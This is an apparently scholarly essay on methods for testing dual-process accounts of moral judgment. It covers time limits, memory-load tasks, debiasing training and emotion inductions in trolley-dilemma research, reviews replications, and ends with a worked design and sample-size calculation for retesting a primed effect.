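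Guessing can push the figure above 50% if people then stick to their guesses. Suppose that 100 people all answer at random the first time, and 50 approve by chance. Those 50 keep their answer, and 20 of the other 50 approve after thinking it over. Of the 70 people who approve in the end, 50 (71%) also approved the first time, although no one had a utilitarian intuition. Guessing is unlikely to be this common, but researchers need to measure it. They can add dilemmas in which the sacrifice would kill more people than it saves, because people who guess will approve of about half of those sacrifices.

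There is some evidence that people do get stuck on hasty answers. In one version of the design, Isler and Yilmaz showed participants their hurried first answer to each reasoning problem and asked them to justify their final one. These participants averaged 0.36 careless mistakes (wrong answers other than the tempting one) in their final answers to three problems, compared with 0.15 for people who justified their answers without a hurried first attempt.

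The second screen also creates demand. Isler and Yilmaz's participants read "Your initial answer was", followed by that answer and a request to revise or confirm it after careful thought. Some people may keep their answer to look consistent, while others may change it to look thoughtful. Researchers often add a cue to the first stage too, by asking for the first answer that comes to mind.

Researchers can reduce these problems by not showing participants their first answer again. They can also have a separate group answer only once, without a time limit. If that group's answers match the final answers of participants who answered twice, the hurried first attempt probably had little effect on those final answers. A test entirely free of consistency pressure requires another group that answers only once, under the time limit.

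### Do utilitarian answers need deliberation?

In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), Greene accepts part of the criticism, writing that De Neys makes "a compelling case" that sacrificial dilemmas don't set a fast process against a slow one. He still thinks that two distinct processes produce conflicting emotional and rational responses, and bases this view mainly on studies of people with brain damage.

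Other evidence still links utilitarian answers to reasoning. *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2020) reports eight studies in which people who reason better or more readily tended to give more utilitarian answers. That is compatible with Bago and De Neys's result, because people who often reason about costs and benefits may come to see the utilitarian answer at once, without having to reflect during the experiment.

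The speed of an answer also doesn't show whether it is right. In *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, De Neys (2020) criticises the assumption that deliberate thinking is correct by definition.

This complicates the usual reading of explicit primes. If most people who approve of harm do so from the start, telling them to trust their intuition should barely change their approval. An emotion induction that lowers it must be doing something else, such as strengthening a competing feeling or prompting people to act out a stereotype. The argument is only suggestive for Capraro and colleagues' results, because they used general statements about harm rather than dilemmas. Having participants answer those statements twice, with no prime, would show whether approval of them is intuitive too.

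### Mistakes that look like effects

In Isler and Yilmaz's experiment, both time limits raised careless mistakes from 0.23 to about 0.4 on three problems, whereas the memory tasks left them about the same. Researchers can see such mistakes on reasoning problems, but they can't easily tell a careless click from a moral judgment on a moral question, because no answer is plainly wrong.

Guessing pulls every percentage towards 50. In Tinghög and colleagues' footbridge dilemma, approval would have risen from 15% to 25% if 29% of the people under time pressure had guessed. The same amount of guessing would have lowered approval in the switch dilemma from 59% to 56%, but approval rose to 66%. Researchers can therefore run a simple test for guessing by comparing dilemmas where most people approve of the action with dilemmas where most people reject it.

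A habit of clicking "yes" fits the numbers better. The utilitarian answer was "yes" in all four dilemmas. If one in eight people under time pressure had said yes to everything, approval would have been 64% for the switch, 26% for the footbridge and 61% for the fumes, close to the actual 66%, 25% and 59%. This doesn't prove that anyone answered that way, and the lifeboat dilemma doesn't fit the pattern. Researchers can rule out this explanation by asking half the participants whether the act is right and the other half whether it is wrong.

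The lifeboat result may come from misreading. In the original text, the injured person "will not survive in any case". When Tinghög and colleagues removed that feature for a later group of students, approval was about 21%, compared with 71% before. So if one hurried reader in ten missed those words, approval would fall by about 5 points, which is the drop they found under time pressure. A comprehension question after the judgment would show how common this misreading is, but researchers shouldn't exclude the people who answer it wrongly, because the time limit itself affects who does.

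Late answers are a smaller problem in this study. The counts and percentages imply that about 20 of the 543 people under time pressure have no recorded answer to each dilemma, presumably because time ran out. If they had all refused, approval in the footbridge dilemma would still be 24% under pressure and 15% in the other group. In the switch dilemma, it would be 64% and 59%, and the difference would no longer be significant. Reporting this worst case takes one extra line and doesn't require any assumptions about how the late people would have answered.

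The short waits that Isler and Yilmaz tested did not increase reflection, perhaps because the controls already took 17 to 19 seconds per problem without being told to, so a forced wait of 10 seconds did not slow most people down. Much longer delays may have more effect when a strong emotion needs time to fade. Isler and Yilmaz cite a study in which a 15-minute delay made people less likely to reject offers in the ultimatum game. When participants judge a one-sentence moral statement, a wait mostly gives them idle time. A comparison between time pressure and a short delay is best interpreted as a comparison between time pressure and normal answering, and a group with no timing instructions can confirm this.

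### Does pressure make people try to look good?

Protzko, Zedelius and Schooler (2019), in *Rushing to Appear Virtuous*, suggest that rushed people give answers that make them look good. In each of two preregistered studies, they had 1,500 Americans mark ten statements about themselves as true or false, such as "I have never intensely disliked anyone". Half had to answer each one within 11 seconds, and half had to think for longer than that. When all participants were analysed in the group they were assigned to, the fast group gave slightly more flattering answers, scoring 5.07 out of 10 against 4.72 in the first study (d = 0.14) and 4.89 against 4.61 in the second (d = 0.11).

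Random clicking would also move these averages towards 5. But Protzko and colleagues found that answers to the different statements were as closely related in the fast group as in the slow one, which wouldn't happen if many people were guessing. Scores in the fast group of the first study were also more spread out, whereas guessing would bunch them together.

Isler and Yilmaz reply that the result may just show that time pressure works, because people who reflect less may describe themselves more favourably as a by-product. Their own data give this little support. The correlation between reflection and flattering self-description was only −0.04, so lowering reflection by 0.4 standard deviations, about what their time limits did, would raise flattering self-description by less than 0.02 standard deviations. They also found no difference in flattering self-description between their 18 conditions,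 but participants answered those questions after the time limits had ended.

Other results suggest that the effect isn't general. In *Detecting faking-good response style in personality questionnaires with four choice alternatives*, honest respondents didn't describe themselves more favourably under time pressure. *Does Honesty Require Time?* describes a preregistered attempt to repeat an experiment in which 72 people had cheated more when rushed. The new experiment had 428 people, and time pressure didn't increase cheating.

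Whether a wish to look good is a confound depends on the hypothesis. If the habit is automatic, it is a kind of intuition, and Protzko and colleagues see it as support for the social heuristics hypothesis. But it would mislead a researcher who wants to know what people intuitively think about harm, because rushed participants might refuse a sacrifice to seem kind. An effect of 0.11 to 0.14 would account for little more than a third of a shift of 0.36, and a wish to look good can't explain why approval of pushing the man rose under time pressure in Tinghög and colleagues' study. Researchers who are still concerned can put a few of these self-description items among the moral questions, under the same time limit, and see whether answers to both change.

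## Using cognitive load

Researchers can also use cognitive load to limit deliberation without hurrying participants. Remembering a pattern of dots takes up working memory, which people use to hold and combine information for a few seconds. Comparing five deaths with one presumably needs working memory too.

Participants can tell that the researchers are distracting them, but they can't tell from the dots they have to memorize whether a distracted person is supposed to approve of pushing a man off a footbridge. They would also find it hard to act out an effect they aren't aware of, and Isler and Yilmaz's participants didn't seem to notice that memory tasks made them reason slightly worse (d of about 0.2).

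### Setting up a dot-pattern task

In their online version, Isler and Yilmaz showed participants a new dot pattern for at most 5 seconds before each question. One group saw four dots in a three-by-three grid, and another saw five dots in a four-by-four grid. After answering each question, participants picked the grid they had seen from four options.

To stop people photographing the grid, Isler and Yilmaz showed it only while participants held down both the Escape and Backspace keys. These keys are at opposite ends of the keyboard, so holding them down takes both hands. Participants practised this first and had to use a computer, not a phone.

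Participants picked the right grid 84% of the time with four dots and 87% with five. Guessing would be right a quarter of the time, so they probably remembered about 79% of the four-dot patterns and 83% of the five-dot patterns.

Memorizing the dots may also have made people hurry a little. Participants with a memory task took a median of 78 or 79 seconds on the five problems, 8 to 15 seconds less than the control groups. Perhaps they wanted to reach the memory test before they forgot the pattern.

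Isler and Yilmaz's control groups saw no dot pattern. Giving the control group an easier pattern is usually better, because both groups then go through the same steps and get the same clues about the study.

Moral dilemmas also take longer to read than these problems. If the pattern comes before the story, participants have to remember it while reading and may misunderstand the story. Researchers can avoid this by showing the story first, then the pattern, and then the proposed sacrifice with the question.

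### Slower utilitarian answers, but no fewer of them

In the best-known load experiment, Greene and colleagues (2008) tested 82 students. Quinlan and Cohen (2025) describe the procedure in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*. Each dilemma appeared on the screen one character at a time. In the load condition, a stream of digits ran below the text, and participants had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. In one dilemma, enemy soldiers will find and kill a group of people, including your baby, unless you smother the baby to stop it crying.

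Greene and colleagues predicted that cognitive load would make utilitarian answers slower, less common, or both. Load slowed utilitarian answers and had no effect on the speed of deontological ones. But participants approved of the sacrifices just as often with load as without it, so the experiment doesn't show that load lowers approval of harm.

Greene and colleagues suggested that participants were determined to "push through" the distraction. Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* objects that this makes sense only if participants already knew they wanted to give a utilitarian answer. It also offers another explanation for the slower answers. Utilitarian answers often depend on how many people will die, and a stream of digits could confuse participants about those numbers. They might then reread the numbers before approving, but would not need to before refusing. Researchers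 could test this by having participants watch for letters, colours or faces instead of digits.

### One life against five, or five hundred

Trémolière and Bonnefon (2014) used dot patterns, which avoid most of this problem. They tested 213 people online. Each person saw a pattern, answered a dilemma and then had to reproduce the pattern. Having to remember more dots lowered approval of the sacrifice when it would save five people, but not when it would save five hundred.

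Trémolière and Bonnefon argue that approving the sacrifice is so easy when five hundred lives are at stake that it takes little working memory. Quinlan and Cohen describe a different interpretation by other researchers, who point out that people given the easier pattern approved about equally often whether the sacrifice saved five lives or five hundred, so the number of lives mattered only under heavy load. This is a problem for Greene's account, under which people with less capacity to weigh consequences should pay less attention to the numbers.

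The paper then claims that load increased approval, which doesn't follow, since approval fell in one version and stayed the same in the other.

### The pooled evidence

Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, combined 68 studies of sacrificial dilemmas with 14,003 participants. The average effect across all the manipulations was g = 0.06 in the direction Greene's account predicts (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12, p = .057). Of the 109 effects, 21 came from load manipulations, including Tinghög and colleagues' null result with 311 students. The average effect of load alone didn't differ significantly from zero.

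Even 0.06 may be too high, because small studies with results against Greene's account seem to be missing from the published literature. Rehren corrected for this in two ways and got estimates of −0.02 and −0.11, though the second method tends to overcorrect. The estimate was 0.03 when the analysis was restricted to hands-on dilemmas like the footbridge, which Greene considers the proper test.

These results further weaken Capraro and colleagues' defence of their primes, but they provide little evidence about the emotion induction. Most of Rehren's induction studies told people to think carefully or answer intuitively, or gave them trick questions first. Only one study in the whole set, with 43 people, told people to decide by feeling, and it combined that instruction with a memory task.

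### Separating two reasons for refusing

A participant may refuse to smother a baby to save other people because the act repels her, or because she hasn't given much weight to their lives. In *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, Conway and Gawronski (2013) tried to measure these two influences separately with process dissociation, a method from memory research.

The method needs two versions of each dilemma. *Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others* describes ten such pairs. In the incongruent version of the baby dilemma, smothering the baby saves the townspeople from being murdered. In the congruent version, it only saves them from forced labour, so concern for outcomes and aversion to harm both favour refusing.

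Let U be the chance that concern for outcomes decides the answer, and let D be the chance that aversion to harm decides it when concern for outcomes doesn't. If neither does, the participant accepts the harm. So people should reject harm in incongruent dilemmas with probability (1 − U) × D, and in congruent ones with probability U + (1 − U) × D. Rearranging gives the two equations:

- U = share rejecting harm in congruent dilemmas − share rejecting it in incongruent dilemmas
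- D = share rejecting harm in incongruent dilemmas ÷ (1 − U)

In the invented example below, load and stronger aversion have the same effect on ordinary, incongruent dilemmas, and only the congruent versions distinguish them.

| Condition | Reject harm, congruent | Reject harm, incongruent | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | 80% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Memory task | 75% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.67 |
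| Stronger aversion to harm | 90% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.83 |

For the memory task, U is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25, and D is 0.50 ÷ 0.75 = 0.67.

Conway and Gawronski had 56 students answer dilemmas with or without a string of characters to remember. Students with the memory task had a lower U but an unchanged D. According to *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?*, the conventional analysis also showed fewer utilitarian choices under load.

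This result supports Greene's account better than his own load experiment does, but with only 56 people, a significant difference is likely to be larger than the true effect. Rehren pooled 12 process dissociation studies, which used various manipulations and included 2,577 people in total. The average effect on U was 0.11 in the predicted direction (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.23).

### What the two estimates assume

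Quinlan and Cohen mainly object that process dissociation assumes much of what researchers use it to test. The equations assume that when concern for outcomes decides an answer, it always produces the utilitarian one, so any mistake looks like a lack of concern for outcomes.

This is a serious problem for load experiments, because distracted people probably make more slips. If load didn't change anyone's moral thinking in the example above but made a fifth of the answers random, people would reject harm in 74% of congruent dilemmas and 42% of incongruent ones. U would fall from 0.40 to 0.32, but D only from 0.67 to 0.62. If D had started at 0.50, it wouldn't have changed, and the random answers would have looked like a selective loss of concern for outcomes.

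The estimates also depend on which process the model puts first. In these equations, aversion to harm matters only when concern for outcomes hasn't already decided the answer, but on Greene's account, aversion is the faster process. If it came first, D would be the share who reject harm in incongruent dilemmas, and the same percentages for the memory task would mean that load raised D from 0.40 to 0.50 as well as lowering U from 0.67 to 0.50. So the finding that load leaves aversion unchanged depends partly on the model.

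The best defence of the method is that the two estimates behave differently in ways that make sense. Conway and Gawronski found that people with a higher U had a higher need for cognition, while people with a higher D had more empathic concern and were more religious. A manipulation meant to increase empathy raised D but not U. In *The Process Dissociation of Moral Judgments*, Conway argues from such results that the estimates capture the underlying processes better than ordinary dilemma answers do.

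Random clicking couldn't easily produce all of these results, so the estimates probably measure something about how people respond to harm and to outcomes. But random clicking could explain a drop in U under load. Conway cites the load result as evidence that U measures thinking about outcomes. Researchers who accept that argument can't use the same result to test whether thinking about outcomes takes effort.

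Gawronski and other colleagues later developed the CNI model, which adds a third estimate, of a general preference for doing nothing. That helps if distracted people tend to choose inaction whatever the consequences, but Quinlan and Cohen point out that this model doesn't account for slips either.

### Weak effects and ambiguous null results

Most load experiments have been too small. Of the 18 studies in Rehren's table that used load alone, half had fewer than 180 participants. Two groups of 90 give an 80% chance of detecting a d of about 0.42, twice the effect that memory tasks had on reasoning problems in Isler and Yilmaz's study. Detecting a d of 0.2 with the same probability takes about 390 people per group, and only one of the 18 studies, with 801 people, was that large. If load affects moral judgments half as much as it affects reasoning, a study needs about 1,600 people per group.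 Having the same people answer some dilemmas with load and others without would reduce these numbers.

When a load experiment finds no effect, deliberation may not matter for the judgment, or the load task may have been too easy to prevent deliberation. Thirteen of the 18 studies reported no manipulation check. The other five compared how well people remembered the material, how long they took, or how hard or tiring they found the task. None of these checks shows whether participants reasoned any worse.

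Rehren argues that if the manipulations didn't work, the studies are uninformative and so can't support Greene's account. That is right, but then they can't count against it either. Across all types of manipulation, studies with a successful manipulation check averaged an effect of 0.11 (p = .039), although this wasn't significantly higher than the average in the other studies. A null result is more informative if the researcher has already tested the load task on reasoning problems with different participants.

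Participants may also neglect one task for the other. If they ignore the dots, they can deliberate normally about the dilemma, but researchers can detect the problem from their poor memory scores. Participants who concentrate on the dots and click any answer to the dilemma will have excellent memory scores. A high memory score therefore doesn't prove that the load worked as intended, and a bonus for remembering the dots could make careless answers more common.

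Researchers shouldn't drop everyone who fails the memory test. More participants should fail with the harder pattern, so excluding them would unbalance the groups. Including congruent dilemmas, in which almost everyone should reject the proposed action, would help detect careless answers.

### Why tiring people out first is no substitute

Researchers used to avoid dividing participants' attention by giving them a demanding task before the moral questions rather than during them. The idea, called ego depletion, was that self-control draws on a limited supply, so people who have just used some of it will deliberate less.

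Two large replication projects found almost no sign that a tiring task reduces self-control afterward. Hagger and colleagues (2016) found an effect of d = 0.04 across 23 laboratories and about 2,100 people, and Vohs and colleagues (2021) found d = 0.06 across 36 laboratories and about 3,500 people. If the task barely reduces self-control, researchers can't use it to learn much about how moral judgments change when people deliberate less.

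Rehren found a larger average effect on dilemma judgments for ego depletion than for load, though the depletion effect was not significantly different from zero. This does not clearly favour depletion, because only two of the ten depletion studies in Rehren's table used a tiring mental task. In the others, researchers kept people awake, made them anxious or stressed, or had them cycle hard. Stress and anxiety are likely to change people's emotions as well as their ability to deliberate, so a change in moral judgment after such a manipulation could have either cause.

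## Raising deliberation or emotion without asking for it

Time limits and memory tasks can only reduce deliberation, but many hypotheses are about increasing it. Greene's account, for example, also predicts more approval of sacrifices when people think harder than usual. Other hypotheses are about emotion. Researchers testing any of these need techniques that add deliberation or feeling, and most such techniques give participants more clues about the study's purpose than a countdown does.

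### Training, justification and payment

Isler and Yilmaz recommend three techniques for making people more reflective, all of which improved performance on reasoning problems (d of about 0.2 to 0.6). The strongest is debiasing training. In the version that Isler and colleagues developed for online studies, participants answer three questions with tempting wrong answers:

- How many of each animal did Moses take on the ark? (None, because it was Noah's ark.)
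- A study tested 5 engineers and 995 lawyers. Jack, picked at random, is unmarried and introverted, reads science fiction and writes computer programs. Is he more likely to be an engineer or a lawyer? (A lawyer. The description would have to fit engineers 199 times as well as lawyers just to make the odds even.)
- Do sharks or horses kill more people? (Horses.)

After answering each question, participants see the correct answer and an explanation of the bias. They then write four sentences about what they have learned. This takes about three minutes longer than a neutral writing task, and 95% of the people recruited for it finished the study.

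The training ends with a short reason induction, which tells participants to rely on reflection in the next task. Researchers can probably leave this instruction out. Isler and colleagues didn't test the training without it, but the reason induction alone did not improve reasoning scores in the later experiment, so it is unlikely to explain why the training works.

The training questions themselves are harder to fix. Participants who get three trick questions in a row learn that their first answer is usually wrong. A participant who then reads that it is right to harm one innocent person to help several others may treat her revulsion as another wrong first answer and give a higher rating without thinking further. Mixing in questions whose tempting answer is correct would teach people to check their first answer rather than simply reverse it. How far the training carries over to moral questions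 is also uncertain. Isler and colleagues acknowledge that it may only have made people better at tests of this kind.

A simpler method is to have participants justify each answer in a sentence or more, on the same screen as the question. This roughly tripled the time they spent on four trick questions, from 77 seconds to 250. It may work partly because people feel more responsible for their answers and expect others to scrutinise them. That expectation pushes people towards the correct answer on a trick question, but on a moral question it may push them towards whichever answer is easiest to defend in public. Rom's results suggest that people know how their answers to dilemmas look to others. Isler and colleagues warn that justification can encourage socially desirable answers in studies of helpful behaviour, and suggest using training there instead.

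In online studies, both techniques also depend on participants doing their own writing. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in 2023 that at least a third of the Mechanical Turk workers on a summarising task had used a chatbot. Participants who do that can skip the thinking that the writing is meant to cause.

Paying participants for accuracy gives them the fewest cues about how to think. Isler and Yilmaz offered up to £1 for five correct answers, more than double the basic fee of 42 pence. But the footbridge dilemma has no agreed correct answer to reward. Researchers could pay people for correctly recalling the facts of the case, such as how many lives the sacrifice would save. This should make them read more carefully but may not make them weigh the moral considerations. Paying people to match the majority's answer would be worse, because they would report what they think others believe.

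### Reasoning problems before dilemmas

In the best-known attempt to raise deliberation about dilemmas, Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012, *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*) had people solve three trick problems, including the one about the bat and the ball, either before or after judging three sacrificial dilemmas. The researchers neither asked participants to reflect nor praised reason. People who solved the problems first rated the sacrifices as more acceptable.

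In *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)*, Pereira (2024) repeated the experiment with less familiar problems and summarised earlier attempts, including those by Attie and Knobe (2017) and Fereday (2019). The ratings below run from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). The d for Attie and Knobe is calculated from their test statistic.

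| Study | People analysed | Problems first | Dilemmas first | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paxton and colleagues | 92 | 3.77 | 3.25 | 0.43 |
| Attie and Knobe | 298 | 3.19 | 2.99 | 0.13 |
| Fereday | 84 | 3.54 | 3.66 | −0.08 |
| Pereira | 160 | 2.74 | 2.96 | −0.18 |

The average effect in the three later studies, weighted by sample size, is almost exactly zero, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.17. Paxton, Bruni and Greene found the effect again in 2014 with a dilemma based on *Sophie's Choice* (5.5 against 3.0), but that comparison seems to have involved only 17 people. FORRT's entry on *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* lists two replications and classifies both as failed.

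The effect doesn't seem to appear with other philosophical questions either. *Reflection-philosophy order effects and correlations across samples* (Byrd, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which people took a reflection test before or after ten thought experiments about ethics, knowledge and the mind. Taking the test first didn't change their answers to the thought experiments, but doing the thought experiments first improved their test scores.

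That reverse effect is a problem for Pereira's analysis, which excluded the 56 of 241 recruits who solved none of the problems. If judging dilemmas first helps people solve problems, these exclusions may have unbalanced the two groups. Pereira also compared the groups with everyone included, but appears to have treated a missing answer, coded as −99, as a real rating, so that comparison doesn't show whether the exclusions mattered.

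Paxton and colleagues' second piece of evidence was that, among people who did the problems first, those who solved more of them approved of the sacrifices more (r = 0.39). There was no such link among people who did the dilemmas first. In Pereira's study, the correlations were 0.24 and 0.11, and they did not differ significantly (p = .42). Even a solid correlation would not necessarily mean that people were overriding a first impression. Baron, Scott and colleagues (2015), in *Why does the Cognitive Reflection Test (sometimes) predict utilitarian moral judgment*, found that reasoning problems with no obvious tempting answer can predict utilitarian judgments just as well.

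The null results most likely occurred because trick questions alone don't make people more reflective. Someone who falls for the bat-and-ball question gets no feedback, so she has no reason to change how she thinks about the next page. Gouiran and Cova (2024), in *Intellectually Rigorous but Morally Tolerant*, suggest more generally that experiments on reflection and dilemmas may be difficult to replicate because their methods fail to change how much people reflect. If so, the failed replications are evidence against the technique but don't test Greene's prediction.

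### When people do think about their reasons

Other techniques have produced effects, though not the ones Greene's account predicts. Ward and King's participants judged odd but harmless acts less harshly when they had to explain themselves first. In three experiments on dilemmas, *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* compared people who thought about their reasons with people who answered intuitively or who thought about their intuitions. Those who thought about reasons paid more attention to whether an action broke a moral rule, but *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports that they didn't become more sensitive to consequences.

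The group that thought about intuitions is a useful comparison because it also had something to think about, which makes a difference between the groups harder to attribute to thinking in general. But instructions that name reasons and intuitions are close to explicit primes. The result may also reflect which reasons are easiest to put into words. "Killing is wrong" comes to mind faster than an argument about expected deaths, and asking for a written justification would probably favour it too.

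Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) looked at order effects instead. People's judgments about trolley cases depend on the order in which they read the cases, and careful thought ought to reduce that influence. They made some philosophers and other academics wait before answering and encouraged them to consider different versions of the case. Order and wording affected these people's answers as much as everyone else's. The encouragement to reflect is itself a cue, but each participant saw only one order, so it's hard to see how they could have used the cue to fake this result. Order effects are therefore a useful outcome for researchers worried about demand.

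Most dilemma studies ask whether the sacrifice is acceptable, whereas a utilitarian thinks one *should* make it. Gouiran and Cova cite two studies by Royzman and colleagues in which people who did better on reasoning problems were more likely to call the sacrifice permissible but optional (r = 0.17 and 0.29), but no more likely to call it both permissible and required (r = −0.03 and −0.13). Gouiran and Cova's own studies, with 455 and 428 people, suggest that reflective people are more lenient about moral violations in general, including minor ones where nobody gains. If training leads people to rate a sacrifice as more acceptable, it may have made them more tolerant without making them more utilitarian. Also asking whether one should make the sacrifice would help distinguish these effects.

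### Film clips, music and moods

To change emotion without mentioning it, researchers usually induce incidental emotion, a feeling unrelated to the moral question. In Valdesolo and DeSteno's 2006 experiment, 79 people watched either five minutes of television comedy or a documentary about a Spanish village, then judged the footbridge and switch dilemmas. Ten of the 41 who watched the comedy approved of pushing the man (24%), compared with 3 of the other 38 (8%). The clip made no difference in the switch dilemma.

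Greene's account predicts this result if amusement offsets the aversion to pushing. The result is fragile, though, because the difference would no longer have been significant if one of those ten people had refused.

Participants can easily tell that a comedy clip or cheerful music is meant to put them in a good mood, especially if a question about their mood follows. But, as with a time limit, they can't easily guess which answer the researchers expect. Presenting the clip as part of a separate study further hides its connection to the dilemmas. Music can keep playing while people answer, which helps because the mood from a clip may fade after the first dilemma or two.

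### Disgust and cleanliness

Research of this kind has used disgust more than any other emotion. Researchers have participants smell something foul or drink something bitter, and predict that the participants will judge wrongdoing more harshly because they mistake their disgust for a reaction to the act.

Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does incidental disgust amplify moral judgment?*, pooled 50 published and unpublished studies and found that disgust had an average effect of d = 0.11 on moral judgment. After they corrected for publication bias, the effect was −0.01. They regard 0.11 as an upper limit because many of the studies had confounds. Detecting an effect of 0.11 would take about 1,300 people per group.

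Johnson and colleagues (2016) later induced disgust in two samples totalling 1,412 people in *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments* and found no direct effect on how harshly they judged. They also found no sign of an effect among people who are especially aware of their bodily states, although according to the theory these people should be the most affected. Landy and Goodwin had found the largest effects for tastes and smells, but in 2020 Ghelfi and colleagues had 11 teams repeat a bitter-drink experiment with 1,137 people and found no clear effect.

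Cleanliness cues, by contrast, are supposed to make people more lenient. Huang (2014), in *Does cleanliness influence moral judgments?*, describes the original experiment by Schnall and colleagues, in which 40 students unscrambled sentences containing neutral words or words about cleanliness. The cleanliness group judged six acts less harshly (d = −0.60, p = .06). A replication with 208 students found an effect of d = −0.01. A second experiment, in which 43 students either washed their hands or didn't, also failed to replicate in a sample of 126 students.

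Huang proposed that cleanliness words affect only people who pay them little attention, and found support for this in experiments with 440 and 436 people. Those told to rush through the sentences judged more leniently after cleanliness words, while those told to do their best showed no significant difference. Even if Huang is right, the technique would suit very few studies, because participants who skim the materials will skim the dilemmas too. Researchers would also learn little about emotion from it, because Schnall and colleagues measured nine feelings in order to rule out that the words had changed them.

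These failures are compatible with the finding that easily disgusted people judge more harshly. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, put the correlation at 0.23, using data from 72,443 people. But easily disgusted people may differ from others in many other ways, and a foul smell doesn't make someone easily disgusted.

### Why an induced mood may be the wrong emotion

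Greene's account is about a bad feeling towards the act of pushing. A foul smell tests the account only if people mistake their reaction to the smell for a feeling about the act, so a null result may mean that emotion doesn't drive the judgment, or only that people know what is making them feel sick. With disgust, it is also unclear whether the two feelings are the same. Mancini (2025) notes in *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* that researchers still disagree about whether wrongdoing causes physical disgust or whether "moral disgust" is only a figure of speech.

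Two emotions that are equally pleasant can also have opposite effects. Strohminger, Lewis and Meyer reported in 2011 that mirth made people more willing to accept violations of moral rules, while elevation, the uplifting feeling of seeing someone do good, made them less willing. A hypothesis about "positive emotion" is therefore too vague to test with a single clip.

Mood may also affect how carefully people think, and techniques meant to increase deliberation may change it. Isler and colleagues found that people felt more positive after debiasing training than after a neutral writing task (d = 0.27), and more so when they also justified their answers (d = 0.44). If training raised approval of pushing the man, its effect on mood could be part of the reason. Measuring mood in a separate group that does the training but sees no dilemmas would show how much the training changes mood.

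Researchers can instead change the feeling that the case itself arouses, for example by naming the victim or showing a photograph of them. Whatever people then feel is at least about the victim. But in a trolley case, showing a photograph of the victim and none of the five people on the track also suggests that the researcher sides with the victim, and it gives participants new information as well as changing what they feel. Showing photographs of everyone, or of the victim to one group and the five to another, would make the hint less one-sided.

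No technique for increasing deliberation or emotion is both as free of cues as a memory task and reliably strong. To increase deliberation, it is probably best to give one group training (without its last line) and ask a separate group for written justifications. Training may push people away from their first answer, and justification may push them towards a presentable one, so a shift that appears in both groups is harder to attribute to either effect.

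| Hypothesis is about | Technique | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Less effort | Time limit | More careless answers and misreading |
| Less effort | Memory task | Weak effect, so it needs very large samples |
| More effort | Debiasing training without the final instruction | Teaches people to distrust their first answer |
| More effort | Written justification | Favours answers that are easy to defend |
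| More effort | Payment for accuracy | Moral questions have no correct answer to pay for |
| More effort | Reasoning problems first | No average effect on dilemmas in later studies |
| A particular emotion | Film clip or music | Changes general mood, and perhaps how carefully people think |
| A particular emotion | Disgusting smell or taste | Little or no effect on moral judgments |
| A particular emotion | Name or photograph of the victim | Adds information and hints at whom to favour |

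## A worked design for retesting a primed effect

This design retests the finding that people told to rely on emotion or intuition approve less of instrumental harm than people told to rely on reason, but no less of impartial beneficence. It keeps the two primes that Capraro and colleagues used and adds a group with no instruction, three techniques in which participants aren't told to rely on emotion or reason, and people who try to predict the results. It needs several thousand participants, mainly because some of the less transparent techniques have weak effects.

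### Seven groups

| Group | Before or while rating the statements | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | Nothing | Shows which prime moved the answers |
| Emotion induction | Read the short text from the original third study | Produces the effect under test |
| Reason induction | Read the matching text about reason | Completes the original comparison |
| Time pressure | Have 5 seconds for each answer | Limits deliberation without mentioning emotion |
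| Memory task | Remember five dots in a four-by-four grid | Limits deliberation without a deadline |
| Debiasing training | Do the long training, without its final instruction | Increases deliberation |
| Predictors | Guess how someone else would answer | Measures the lay theory |

The first six groups rate the nine statements of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. *OUS English Original*, the published form of the scale, alternates between statements about beneficence (odd-numbered) and harm (even-numbered). If the prime wears off while participants are rating the statements, keeping this order means the fading will affect both scores about equally.

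The original studies had no unprimed group. In two older unprimed samples from Kahane and colleagues, approval of instrumental harm averaged 3.37 and 3.31. Every primed group in the original studies scored higher, including the groups told to rely on emotion or intuition (3.54 to 4.00). The gap may mean that the reason text raised approval and the emotion text never lowered it, or it may reflect differences between the samples, because Kahane and colleagues recruited different people and excluded those who failed attention checks. Telling these explanations apart requires an unprimed group in the same study.

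Isler and Yilmaz found that the reason induction didn't improve performance on reasoning problems, which makes it useful here. If the induction still raises approval of harm above the unprimed level, better reasoning is an unlikely explanation.

The 5-second time limit needs adapting because the nine statements are 18 to 38 words long and take roughly 5 to 10 seconds to read. A clock that starts with the statement would mostly measure reading speed. Researchers can instead show each statement alone for a quarter of a second per word, then add the answer scale and start the clock. The other groups should get the same reading time. In Isler and Yilmaz's 5-second group, only 30% of answers to reasoning problems arrived within the limit, even though the text appeared 2 seconds before the options.

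The retest should also leave out Isler and Yilmaz's on-screen prompts. One prompt for the training group, "Pause and reconsider your initial answer", suggests that the first answer is wrong. Without the prompts, the techniques may work less well than they did in the earlier experiment, so the retest has to measure their strength again.

Each predictor reads about one participant, who is given the emotion text, the reason text, 5 seconds to answer, or no instruction. In a footnote, Capraro and colleagues allow for predictions about manipulations other than primes, and the 5-second version would show whether people also have a lay theory about speed. With 200 predictors per version, the study can detect a predicted difference of d = 0.3 and, if the average predictions match, rule out a larger one.

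### How many people each comparison needs

For a comparison between two groups of equal size, the number of people per group is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual two-sided .05 significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A d of 0.30, the result for harm in the original third study, gives 15.7 ÷ 0.09, or about 175 people per group.

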